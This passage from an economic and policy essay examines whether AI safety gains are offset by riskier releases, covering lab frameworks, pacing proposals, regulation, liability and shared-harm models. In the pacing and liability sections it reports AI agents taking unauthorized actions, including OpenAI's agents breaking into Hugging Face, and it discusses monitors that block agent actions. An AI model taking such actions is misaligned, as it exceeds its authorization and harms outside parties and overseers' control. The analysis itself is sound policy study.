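The current policy also has three clauses about competitors. Two apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument itself, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary.

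Under the third clause, which applies more widely, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better and Anthropic could copy it at a similar cost, though Anthropic might not delay anything in the meantime. One company's safety gain could therefore spread to another, a possibility that the theories of offsetting leave out.

None of these clauses requires a delay in a close race against a rival with weak safeguards. Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but that decision would rest on its own judgement.

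Some companies go further and allow themselves to weaken safeguards after a rival releases a similar model with less protection. OpenAI added such a provision to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Before adjusting its safeguards, the company must confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly. The reasoning is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second source adds little danger.

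GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* challenges this reasoning. A company can easily misjudge how capable a rival's model is or how well its safeguards work. Even if the company is right, loosening its own safeguards to match the rival's leaves total harm unchanged only for some kinds of danger. Someone determined to misuse AI may switch to the less protected model anyway, but accidents grow with the number of users. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to 100 of its 10 million users. If the company loosens its safeguards to match a rival whose rate is three times as high, it will endanger 300 users, and the rival's users will be no safer.

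The GovAI analysis also warns that standards could collapse suddenly if one company's lapse prompts several others to follow, or erode through changes too small to notice. Neither is risk compensation, because no safety gain triggers it. In Wilde's terms, the target level of risk rises. A rule tied to rivals is therefore a poor reference point for homeostasis, since one careless competitor can raise the risk that everyone else accepts.

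### Did Fable 5 return risk to an earlier level?

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, then released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June. These two decisions are the best public test of whether release rules hold risk at a target level.

The safeguards probably allowed the release. But they must have been nearly finished a week earlier, when Anthropic said that nobody had yet built good enough ones. Anthropic built them in order to release the model, so it was not responding to an earlier safety gain by adopting a bolder plan. The sequence shows that the company treated safeguards as a condition of release, but not how much protection it would have required if they had been harder to build.

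The restriction was the company's most prominent act of restraint, but its policy had not required it, so the company also had no written level of risk to return to. Williams and Freund say that the old policy had listed hacking only as an ability under assessment, and that version 3.0 dropped even that reference two months before the restriction. The current policy covers four kinds of danger: two levels of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

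The design of Fable 5 does suggest an informal target. If its filters sent every request about hacking to a weaker model, the public would get about as much help with hacking as that model could give, and a much stronger model for everything else. The risk from hacking would then be close to its level before the release. Homeostasis predicts this result, but one would also expect it from a company that wants to sell a better model without being blamed for cyberattacks.

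Testing the prediction would require estimates of the harm that hackers caused with Anthropic's public models before and after June. The company would also have to say in advance how large an increase in harm would make it withdraw the model. Without those figures, the public record is consistent with harm returning to its old level, rising modestly or falling modestly.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

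In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry should advance capabilities slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thought a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could have caused a catastrophe. He wanted independent evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement with authoritarian governments.

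Pacing lowers the risk only if C grows more slowly than S, so keeping up is a modest goal. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could pace themselves without danger because they knew where the safe threshold was, but Amodei's proposal does not identify one.

Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had already paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in July, one of which involved unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5. Five months earlier, the company had dropped its promise to pause, but it paused anyway. This response to the incidents fits Reason's account of frightened managers better than it fits a fixed target level of risk.

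At the end of November, Amodei said Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This delay did not follow an accident. He called it "very substantial" given that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic may extend the delay if its safety progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This is an unusually clear case of binding restraint, since better safety work will directly allow more capability. But outsiders again cannot check the company's judgement of what is satisfactory.

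*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also called for a legal speed limit on using AI to build more capable AI. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, and Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day version. A better safeguard does not shorten a fixed wait, so the company keeps more of the safety gain than it would under a ceiling on harm, at least until the wait ends.

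The effect of these steps depends on the length of the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a 60 to 90 day rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day rule by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research would continue. These figures come from an uncertain forecasting model, but they show that a delay can be expensive for a company and still gain little time. Lifland thought that making the risk very small would take many years. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

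Amodei's defence is that Anthropic can pull competitors towards better practices, most effectively when it is ahead of them. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals copy the race for capability along with the safety practices, and that those practices are still far from adequate. If so, a reputation for safety could help a company justify moving at a speed that offsets its safety gains.

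### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's reply

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies track perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words, so lower is better. Under his proposal, companies could adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measures, and commit not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The Next Web reported that at the end of the month OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also proposed limits that would change over time, and that companies would show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

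This would be another stepped rule. Each advance in monitoring would allow a more capable model, so the rule's design would let companies use the whole gain for capability. Risk would fall only if the milestones were demanding enough. If passing a limit doubled C but required S to triple, harm would fall by a third, but if S had to rise by only half, harm would rise by a third.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic, publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could game it, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, and perplexity does not capture it.

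Evidence from models that anyone can download supports his concern. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that their general capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as it did among the most advanced models. If the same holds for the most advanced companies, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, and might slow it less once companies put more effort into the uncapped stage. Lifland preferred to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thought perplexity was a better guide than computing power, because much of the progress comes from using computers more efficiently.

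Either cap would give outsiders something to measure, which Anthropic's framework mostly does not. But each covers only part of C, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a numerical limit on expected harm. If perplexity stayed fixed while reinforcement learning improved, C would keep rising between milestones, so the risk could grow even if every company stayed within its limit.

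## Laws and voluntary commitments: which are offset more?

The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed would be voluntary, whereas a government can impose a safeguard on companies that don't want it. There are reasonable arguments for expecting either kind to be offset more.

A legal requirement makes a company safer than it chose to be, and usually reduces its output. Suppose a law makes a company test each model for two extra months. The company may recover the time by dropping a review it did voluntarily, or recover the revenue by giving the model more autonomy than it had planned. This applies Peltzman's argument about compulsory car equipment to firms.

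Someone who adopts a safeguard voluntarily may do so because of the risky thing it makes possible, as Anthropic did when it built the filters for Fable 5 in order to release the model. Other volunteers are simply cautious and would have had few accidents anyway, which makes the safeguard look more effective than it is. Hoy et al. (2023) point out that studies of voluntary car safety devices therefore have to separate the effect of who buys a device from the effect of the device on their driving.

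### Drivers who chose airbags

American drivers could buy cars with airbags for several years before the government required them in new cars from the 1998 model year. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, matching a survey about their cars to accidents reported to the police. During those years, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 switched to one with anti-lock brakes.

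To separate the devices' effect on driving from cautious people's choice to buy them, the researchers estimated the choice of each device and the chance of an accident together, allowing for unmeasured traits, such as caution, that could affect both. They also used insurance discounts and whether the driver had owned another car with the same device, which were meant to make people more likely to buy a device without affecting how they drove. If a discount leads one of two equally careful drivers to buy an airbag, a later difference in their accidents should come from the airbag and the driver's response to it.

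The buyers did seem more cautious than average. Married people, for example, were more likely to buy airbags, while young men and people with driving violations were not. Yet neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. In their view, cautious drivers who already feel safe enough buy airbags to drive faster at the same risk, as the argument about volunteers predicts.

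That conclusion is stronger than their numbers support. They estimated that airbags cut the chance of an evident injury by about 20%, but the margin of error runs from a 69% fall to a 29% rise. They cite engineering predictions of 20% in one place and up to 40% in another, so their estimate implies an offset of 0% or 50%, not 100%. Only 16 accidents in the original sample caused an evident injury or worse, and nobody measured how fast the drivers went.

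Past ownership is also a doubtful way to control for caution, because cautious people are more likely to have owned other cars with airbags. This would make airbags look more protective than they were and hide some of the offset. Maheshri and Winston have since criticized the limitations of data on individual drivers, among other methods.

Seat-belt laws produced little or no offset, but seat belts differ too much from the devices drivers adopt voluntarily for this to show that volunteers offset more. Munich's taxi drivers did not choose their anti-lock brakes, yet they crashed as often with them as without. Offset may depend more on whether drivers can feel the protection than on whether they chose it.

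### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A legal requirement can also affect companies it doesn't apply to. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular market, such as health care. Each can pay to add safety, and the specialist builds on the developer's safety work. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the general model, the finished product or both.

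In one example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the two companies split equally. Adding safety costs each company the square of the amount it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 units, because any more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The finished product therefore has 0.50 units of safety.

Now suppose a law requires the finished product to reach 0.40. The product is already safer than that, but the law gives the developer a reason to add no safety itself. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist would add only its usual 0.25 without the law, but with the law it must add 0.40 to sell the product at all. The developer then collects half the revenue and spends nothing on safety, so its profit rises from 0.19 to 0.20. The specialist still makes a small profit and stays in the market, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

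The table shows the results for several rules, using the same settings.

| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Product 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Product 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Product 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
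| General model 0.50, product 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum of 0.30 changes nothing, because half the revenue from a product that unsafe would be worth less to the developer than its current profit. The rule lowers safety only when the minimum is between about 0.38 and 0.50. A minimum above 0.50 requires more safety than the market was already providing, so safety rises.

With strong requirements on both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. An informal promise could not have achieved this, because each company would gain by doing less than it had agreed. A strong requirement on the finished product alone also doubles safety in this example, but it leaves the specialist with no profit. The requirement on the developer therefore mainly changes which company pays for safety.

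Laufer and colleagues proved that, under similar cost assumptions, some weak rule for specialists will backfire whenever both companies would have invested in safety and performance without regulation. If customers paid nothing for safety, the companies would have no voluntary safety work to lose. A rule that applies only to the general-purpose developer does not backfire in their model.

This is crowding out rather than risk compensation. The offset fraction is undefined for the 0.40 rule because the product already met the requirement, so the safety gain was zero.

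The model assumes that the specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. A medical software company can add checks to a chatbot's advice, but it may not be able to find or remove hidden dangerous behaviour in an AI system that someone else trained. If so, a developer that relied on specialists to meet the rules could do more damage than the example suggests.

### Promises with penalties

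Voluntary commitments work only if companies have a reason to keep them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of teams racing to dominate a market with AI. Safety precautions are costly and slow a team down, but a team that skips them risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Over time, teams copy the strategies that earn the most.

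When skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, their formulas give three ranges of risk. If the chance of disaster is below 33%, teams do better overall by taking the risk. If it is above 78%, teams choose to be careful without regulation. Between those figures, teams would do better if everyone were careful, but careless strategies still spread.

Punishing every careless team can help in the middle range of danger, but it also discourages worthwhile risks when the danger is low. Han and colleagues instead let teams promise to be careful before the race. A promise takes effect only if both teams make it, and a rival or an outside institution can slow down a team that breaks it. Teams that refuse to promise can take risks without punishment. But teams that make and keep promises are careful only when the other team has promised too, so a team that refuses usually faces a careless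 rival. This arrangement produced more safety in the middle range than punishment alone, without suppressing useful risk-taking when the danger was low.

The penalties matter because cheating teams in this model cannot avoid them, while Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without incurring one. The model also counts only the racing teams' gains and losses. A 30% chance of disaster would look much less acceptable if the disaster hurt other people.

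Teams in the model can only be careful or careless. They cannot adopt a promised safeguard and then use the extra safety to build something more dangerous, so the model provides little evidence about offsetting. Its result is a reason to expect that enforceable promises would increase safety work, but not that companies would keep the resulting safety gain.

### What current rules require

Three laws and one voluntary agreement now set the main rules for leading AI developers in the European Union and the United States, and none of them sets a numerical limit on risk.

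| Rule | Fixes safeguards? | Caps risk? | Requires disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Requires testing and security, but leaves many details open | Only at a level the company judges acceptable, under a voluntary code | Yes, mostly to regulators |
| California's SB 53 | No, but companies must follow their own published rules | No | Yes, to the public and the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, but companies must follow their own published rules | No | Yes, to the public and the state |
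| White House accord | Requires controls, but companies set the standards | No | Only a plan for the controls |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The strictest duties cover the most powerful models, which the law generally identifies by the amount of computation used to train them. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

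A code of practice that most leading Western developers signed adds detail. Each company defines which risks it considers acceptable and goes ahead with a model only if the model's risks meet that standard with a safety margin. Like the ceilings in companies' own safety frameworks, this allows a company to offset a whole safety gain by taking more risk. Better tests could also lead to more risk-taking, since a company that is more certain how dangerous a model is can justify a smaller margin.

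California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train the largest models. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law does not set a minimum level of safety for models. A company can raise the level of capability at which its strictest safeguards apply, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The company could therefore legally offset all of a safety gain, though outsiders would see that its framework had changed.

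New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law, but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have capped risk, though vaguely, but it was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

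Both state laws regulate developers of general models, so they avoid the arrangement that backfires in the model by Laufer and colleagues. The EU regulates general models and has separate requirements for high-risk products, such as software that screens job applicants. The backfire could occur there if developers of general models relied on product makers to do safety work that the developers would otherwise have done.

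OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. Its four layers are safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

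The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

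According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". If the controls work, companies may let AI agents run longer without supervision or give them access to more systems, much as users of Claude Code did when an automated check replaced manual approval. An auditor who checked only whether the controls worked would miss this response.

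Companies may also have signed the accord hoping to avoid a stricter law. If so, they had an incentive to promise things they already did, such as having a safety team. Such promises would lead to little offsetting, but only because they would add little safety.

### A study that could measure the offset

No study has yet measured offsetting under any of these four rules, because the rules are too new and cover most of the leading developers at once, which leaves few similar companies for comparison.

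A company could introduce the accord's controls gradually, which would let researchers compare voluntary and mandatory adoption. Suppose it has a new monitor that blocks dangerous actions by the AI agents its engineers use. Researchers could ask every engineering team whether it wants the monitor, then assign it by lottery regardless of the answers. Teams that wanted it and got it would represent volunteers, and teams that got it against their wishes would show how people respond to a mandate. The remaining teams would keep their existing protections and provide a comparison for each group.

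Researchers could measure the safety gain by running the monitor on records from the teams that worked without it and counting the harmful actions it would have blocked. They should also record how long the agents ran unattended and which systems the agents could reach, to see where any offset came from. The table gives invented results for a monitor that would block half of all harmful actions if nobody changed their behaviour.

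| Teams | Harmful actions a month without the monitor | Expected with it | Actual with it | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the monitor | 10 | 5 | 8 | 60% |
| Did not want it | 20 | 10 | 12 | 20% |

In this example, the volunteers cause less harm than the other teams both before and after they get the monitor, but they offset three times as large a share of the safety gain. A study that compared the teams only after they got the monitor would not show this larger offset.

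Engineering teams don't decide which models to sell, so the lottery would not show how a safeguard affects releases. To study that, a company could give its auditor a confidential plan before starting work on a safeguard. The plan would state which models the company would release without the safeguard, to how many customers and with what permissions. The auditor could later compare the plan with what the company did. A company might exaggerate its plan to look restrained later, so the auditor would also need to see the budgets and internal forecasts behind it.

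## When outsiders bear the harm

A driver who speeds up because of better brakes risks their own life, while an AI developer that releases a riskier model mostly risks other people. Although the developer seems to have less reason to keep risk low after a safety gain, a company that ignores harm to others was probably not holding back much before. A new safeguard therefore gives it little reason to take more risk. In a simple mathematical model with invented numbers, a developer that bears less of the harm causes more of it but offsets less of each safety gain.

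### A model of shared harm

Harm is C/S, as in the earlier example of a risk ceiling. The developer earns 10C and spends C²/2 on building and running its system. Each unit of harm costs the world 40, and w is the share of that cost that the developer bears. It chooses C to maximize:

10C − C²/2 − 40wC/S

One more unit of C brings in 10 and costs about C + 40w/S. The developer stops when the two are equal:

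C = 10 − 40w/S

If harm cost the developer nothing, it would choose C = 10. The expected cost of harm lowers that choice by 40w/S, which is the developer's restraint. The table shows what happens when S doubles from 5 to 10.

| Share of harm borne (w) | C at S = 5 | Harm | C at S = 10 | Harm | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.40 | 6 | 0.60 | 200% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.20 | 8 | 0.80 | 33% |
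| 0.1 | 9.2 | 1.84 | 9.6 | 0.96 | 4% |
| 0 | 10 | 2.00 | 10 | 1.00 | 0% |

The developer that bears all the harm triples C, so harm rises to 0.6. If C had stayed the same, harm would have fallen to 0.2. The developer that bears a tenth of the harm was already close to its limit, so it barely changes C. But it still causes more harm than the first developer after the improvement, and it caused more than four times as much before the improvement.

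Harm rises with safety only while C is below half its unrestrained level of 10. A 1% improvement in S cuts the harm from each unit of C by about 1%. It also shrinks the restraint, which is the gap between C and 10, by about 1%, so C rises by about 1% of that gap. This increase is more than 1% of C only if the gap is larger than C, which means C must be below 5. Calculus also shows this, since harm is 10/S − 40w/S² and its slope, −10/S² + 80w/S³, is positive when the restraint, 40w/S, is more than 5.

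With w = 1, harm rises until S reaches 8 and does not fall back to 0.4 until S reaches 20. With w = 0.1, harm stops rising at S = 0.8, so nearly every improvement reduces it. A different cost formula would move the turning point away from one half, but Trammell's condition that a developer can only give up restraint it already has would still apply.

The offset can also be small when the developer bears the harm. With w = 1 and S = 100, the developer chooses C = 9.6, and doubling S produces an offset of only 2%. Commuters, whose risk on each trip is tiny, are in roughly this position.

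### When a large offset does less damage

The 200% offset in the table has a better net outcome than the 4% one. When the first developer raises C from 2 to 6, it gains 24 and causes extra harm worth 16, all of which it bears. When the developer with w = 0.1 raises C from 9.2 to 9.6, it gains 0.24 and causes extra harm worth 1.6, of which other people bear 1.44. These figures leave out whatever customers gain. A regulator who judged companies by their offset fractions would therefore favour the second developer, even though the extra harm it causes exceeds its gain.

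Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, proved a more general version of this point. If people's choices affect only themselves, a free improvement in safety always leaves them better off, however much less care they take. If each person's carelessness also endangers others, the effect on each person is:

direct benefit + (value of others' care × change in others' care)

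Suppose a device is worth 10 to each driver if nobody changes how they drive, and each unit of care by other drivers is worth 4. If everyone responds by taking three fewer units of care, each driver gains 10 from the device but loses 12 from the others' reduced care, so everyone is worse off even though each responded sensibly.

In Hoy and Polborn's model, devices that make an accident less severe always reduce care, as Peltzman expected. Devices that make an accident less likely can increase or reduce it. Better brakes may give a driver more reason to watch the road, because a driver who sees a hazard can do more about it, while rumble strips make it less dangerous to drive tired. Similarly, a more reliable way to stop an AI agent gives its operator more reason to watch it, but backups that undo its mistakes give the operator less. Hoy et al. add that a device that prevents accidents can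 help or hurt other road users, depending on how much of the safety gain its owner offsets by taking less care.

### Liability

Even if a developer suffers no injury itself, a court can raise w above zero by making it pay for the damage it causes. If it pays for half, w is 0.5. In the table, raising w from 0.1 to 1 at S = 10 cuts harm from 0.96 to 0.6. The developer would then have more restraint to give up when safety next improves, but that is a poor reason not to make it pay.

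AI companies now face many such claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states and five sets of private plaintiffs sued OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026. The states mainly accuse it of making unfounded safety claims about products that encouraged violence or suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and exposed children to harm. Most of the alleged victims were users of the product. The 14-year-old boy whose mother sued Google and Character.AI after his suicide was also a user, and the companies agreed to settle that case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

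Other cases involve people who were not using the chatbot. The heirs of an 83-year-old woman allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her, according to Fortune (2025). The widow of a man killed in the Florida State University shooting claims that ChatGPT helped plan the attack, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-May-12-2026* (2026). These claims are harder to win if a court decides that the user's own choices caused the death. A lawsuit raises w only to the extent that the company expects to lose, settle or spend money on its defense.

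The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) explains why victims may struggle to recover damages. Harms can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, partly because companies keep much of their risk management private. The company that trained the model may also share responsibility with the one that built a product with it, the one that deployed the product, and the user. If victims can trace one in a hundred scams to a developer's model, and the developer then pays half the loss, w is only 0.005.

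Even when victims are certain to win in court, a company cannot pay more than it owns. A company with $200 billion in assets that causes $2 trillion in damage bears at most a tenth of it. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) cites the economist Steven Shavell's argument that companies disregard any liability beyond their assets. A start-up selling AI legal advice can reach that limit with a moderate mistake, but a large company reaches it only in a catastrophe.

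Compulsory insurance is one remedy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that premiums make a company pay for expected losses in advance, even if it could never cover the loss itself. Governments must require the insurance because a company has no reason to insure against claims it will never pay. The premium makes the company careful again only if the insurer can judge the risk, which will be hard for new kinds of accident. Hugging Face's chief executive called the break-in by OpenAI's agents "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026).

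### Reputation, regulators and staff

Reputation protects outsiders much less than it protects customers. VoxEU's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets* describes a study of companies that British financial regulators punished between 2001 and 2011. The regulators announced each case only once, after setting the penalty, so the researchers could compare the fine with the fall in the share price over the next few days. On average, lost reputation cost companies about nine times as much as the fine. But when the misconduct had hurt people who did not trade with the company, the announcement had no effect on the share price.

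Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found much the same for polluters, whose market value fell by about as much as their legal penalties. This suggests that investors did not expect customers to punish them further. Customers have reason to leave a company that might cheat them, but little reason to leave a bank that evades taxes or a factory that pollutes someone else's river.

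The Hugging Face break-in falls between these cases. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes it primarily to a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so an outsider could be harmed without a customer being involved. But businesses that give OpenAI's agents access to their computers may worry that something similar could happen to them, so OpenAI could lose sales over harm to someone else.

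Regulators can also make developers pay for harm to outsiders. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and several individual states into the break-in. They object to calling the agents "rogue" because it draws attention away from the managers who decided how to build and test them. If investigators accept that description, OpenAI may bear less of the cost, which would lower w. Iowa's lawsuit, however, focuses on the company's conduct and includes a separate claim about how it tested autonomous agents.

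Conscience can raise w even when no penalty applies. An executive who cares about strangers half as much as about the company will act as though the company bore at least half the harm. Staff who care can refuse to work on a release, resign or go public. Bernard and Hendrix report that several whistleblowers and other internal watchdogs had indicated that OpenAI should know about the dangers in its products. This shows that some staff objected, but also suggests that their objections were not decisive.

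### Where different AI harms fall

AI harms differ greatly in how much of the loss falls on the developer. Wrong answers mostly hurt the people who rely on them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Patients would suffer first, but a hospital that bought the model could cancel its contract or sue.

Sexual deepfakes are near the other end. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, also cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% said that someone had made sexual images of them without their consent. The person who makes the image may be satisfied with the product, while the victim may never have used it and may not know which product it was. The same is true of voice-cloning scams. The ratings below are rough judgements, since nobody has measured w for any of these harms.

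| Harm | Who suffers first | What brings it back to the developer | Share borne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in paid work | The customer | Lost sales and contract claims | Medium to high |
| A chatbot encourages self-harm | The user and their family | Lawsuits, publicity and state investigations | Medium |
| A user attacks someone else | A stranger to the company | Lawsuits in which cause is hard to prove | Low |
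| Scams and sexual deepfakes | People who may never use AI | Very little if nobody can trace the model | Very low |
| The developer's own agents hack a company | The hacked company | Investigations and worried customers | Medium |
| Human extinction | Everyone | The developer and its staff also die | A tiny share, but everything it has |

A company can therefore be careful about harm to its customers and careless about harm to outsiders. It may hold back a chatbot that upsets paying users but release an image generator that could do more harm to strangers. If safeguards improved, the company would offset much of the safety gain by taking more risk with the chatbot, but would offset little of the gain for the image generator. The image generator would remain the more harmful product if the company had never restrained it much.

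### When cheap harm leads to more offsetting

The opposing view is that a developer will use up more of a safety gain when others bear the harm. Modeling Cooperation argued that safety improvements may help most when companies are not safety-conscious, as the model here implies. But it also listed harm to outsiders and missing regulation among the factors that make new technologies more susceptible to risk compensation.

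The opposing view is right if a safeguard protects the developer but not outsiders. Peltzman raised this concern about pedestrians. In the model, suppose w = 0.5 and a safeguard doubles S only for the developer's half of the harm. C rises from 6 to 8. The developer's harm falls from 0.6 to 0.4, but outsiders' harm rises from 0.6 to 0.8, so the total stays at 1.2. The offset is 100%, compared with 33% when the same safeguard protects everyone. With w = 0.1, the offset is still 83%, compared with 4%. Better backups could have this effect if they protect a customer's files from an AI agent but don't stop it from attacking other companies.

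Safety work can also reduce the share of harm that a developer bears. An Illinois bill backed by OpenAI, SB 3444, would limit when people could sue a developer over catastrophes such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Quartz (2026). The limit would apply only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill that would make developers liable for some serious harms to children.

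Suppose a law like SB 3444 lowered w from 0.5 to 0.1 for a developer that doubled S from 5 to 10. C would rise from 6 to 9.6 and harm would fall only from 1.2 to 0.96, an offset of 60% instead of the 33% expected if w stayed at 0.5. If the developer satisfied the law with reports that left S at 5, harm would rise to 1.84. The bill's supporters could argue that companies need some protection from unpredictable claims, but these figures show why that protection should depend on effective safeguards and not just on published reports.

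The model also assumes that the benefits of C level off. If the developer's benefit instead grew with the logarithm of C and it had no other costs, its best C would be proportional to S/w. Doubling S would then double C, so the offset would be 100% whatever the value of w. A developer that bore a tenth of the harm would cause ten times as much harm as one that bore all of it, both before and after the improvement.

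A small share of an enormous harm can also be enough to restrain a developer. Suppose the world's loss from extinction is 40,000 instead of 40, and the developer bears a thousandth of it. The developer's own loss is still 40, so it behaves as in the first row of the table, with C rising from 2 to 6 and an offset of 200%. C = 0 would be best for the world as a whole at either level of safety. Coal owners may have been in a similar position before the Davy lamp, since an explosion that killed miners could also ruin an uninsured pit.

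This kind of restraint depends on the developer believing in the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think AI could plausibly cause human extinction, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. An executive who agrees with the second group has no reason to hold back for fear of extinction, even though an extinction would kill the executive too.

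## Customers' demand for reliable AI as a counterweight

Customers can penalize a developer for failures without going to court, by buying from someone else. If enough of them do, a developer that uses a safety gain to release a bolder product that fails as often as before will lose sales to a rival that uses the gain to reduce failures. Bengio and colleagues say malfunctions can also hurt the industry as a whole by eroding trust and slowing the adoption of AI. In the model of shared harm, lost sales raise w, the developer's share of the harm, just as liability does.

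### Who pays for an AI model's mistakes

AI developers often sell their models to other businesses, whose own customers run into the mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this supply chain with one provider and several competing client firms. For example, the clients might be travel agencies using a chatbot that lowers the cost of each booking but sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancellations. The agency then loses business or pays a penalty, and the provider bears none of this cost directly.

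The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, the agencies add safety training of their own, and finally they decide how much to sell. An agency's cost per booking, before the fee, is:

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

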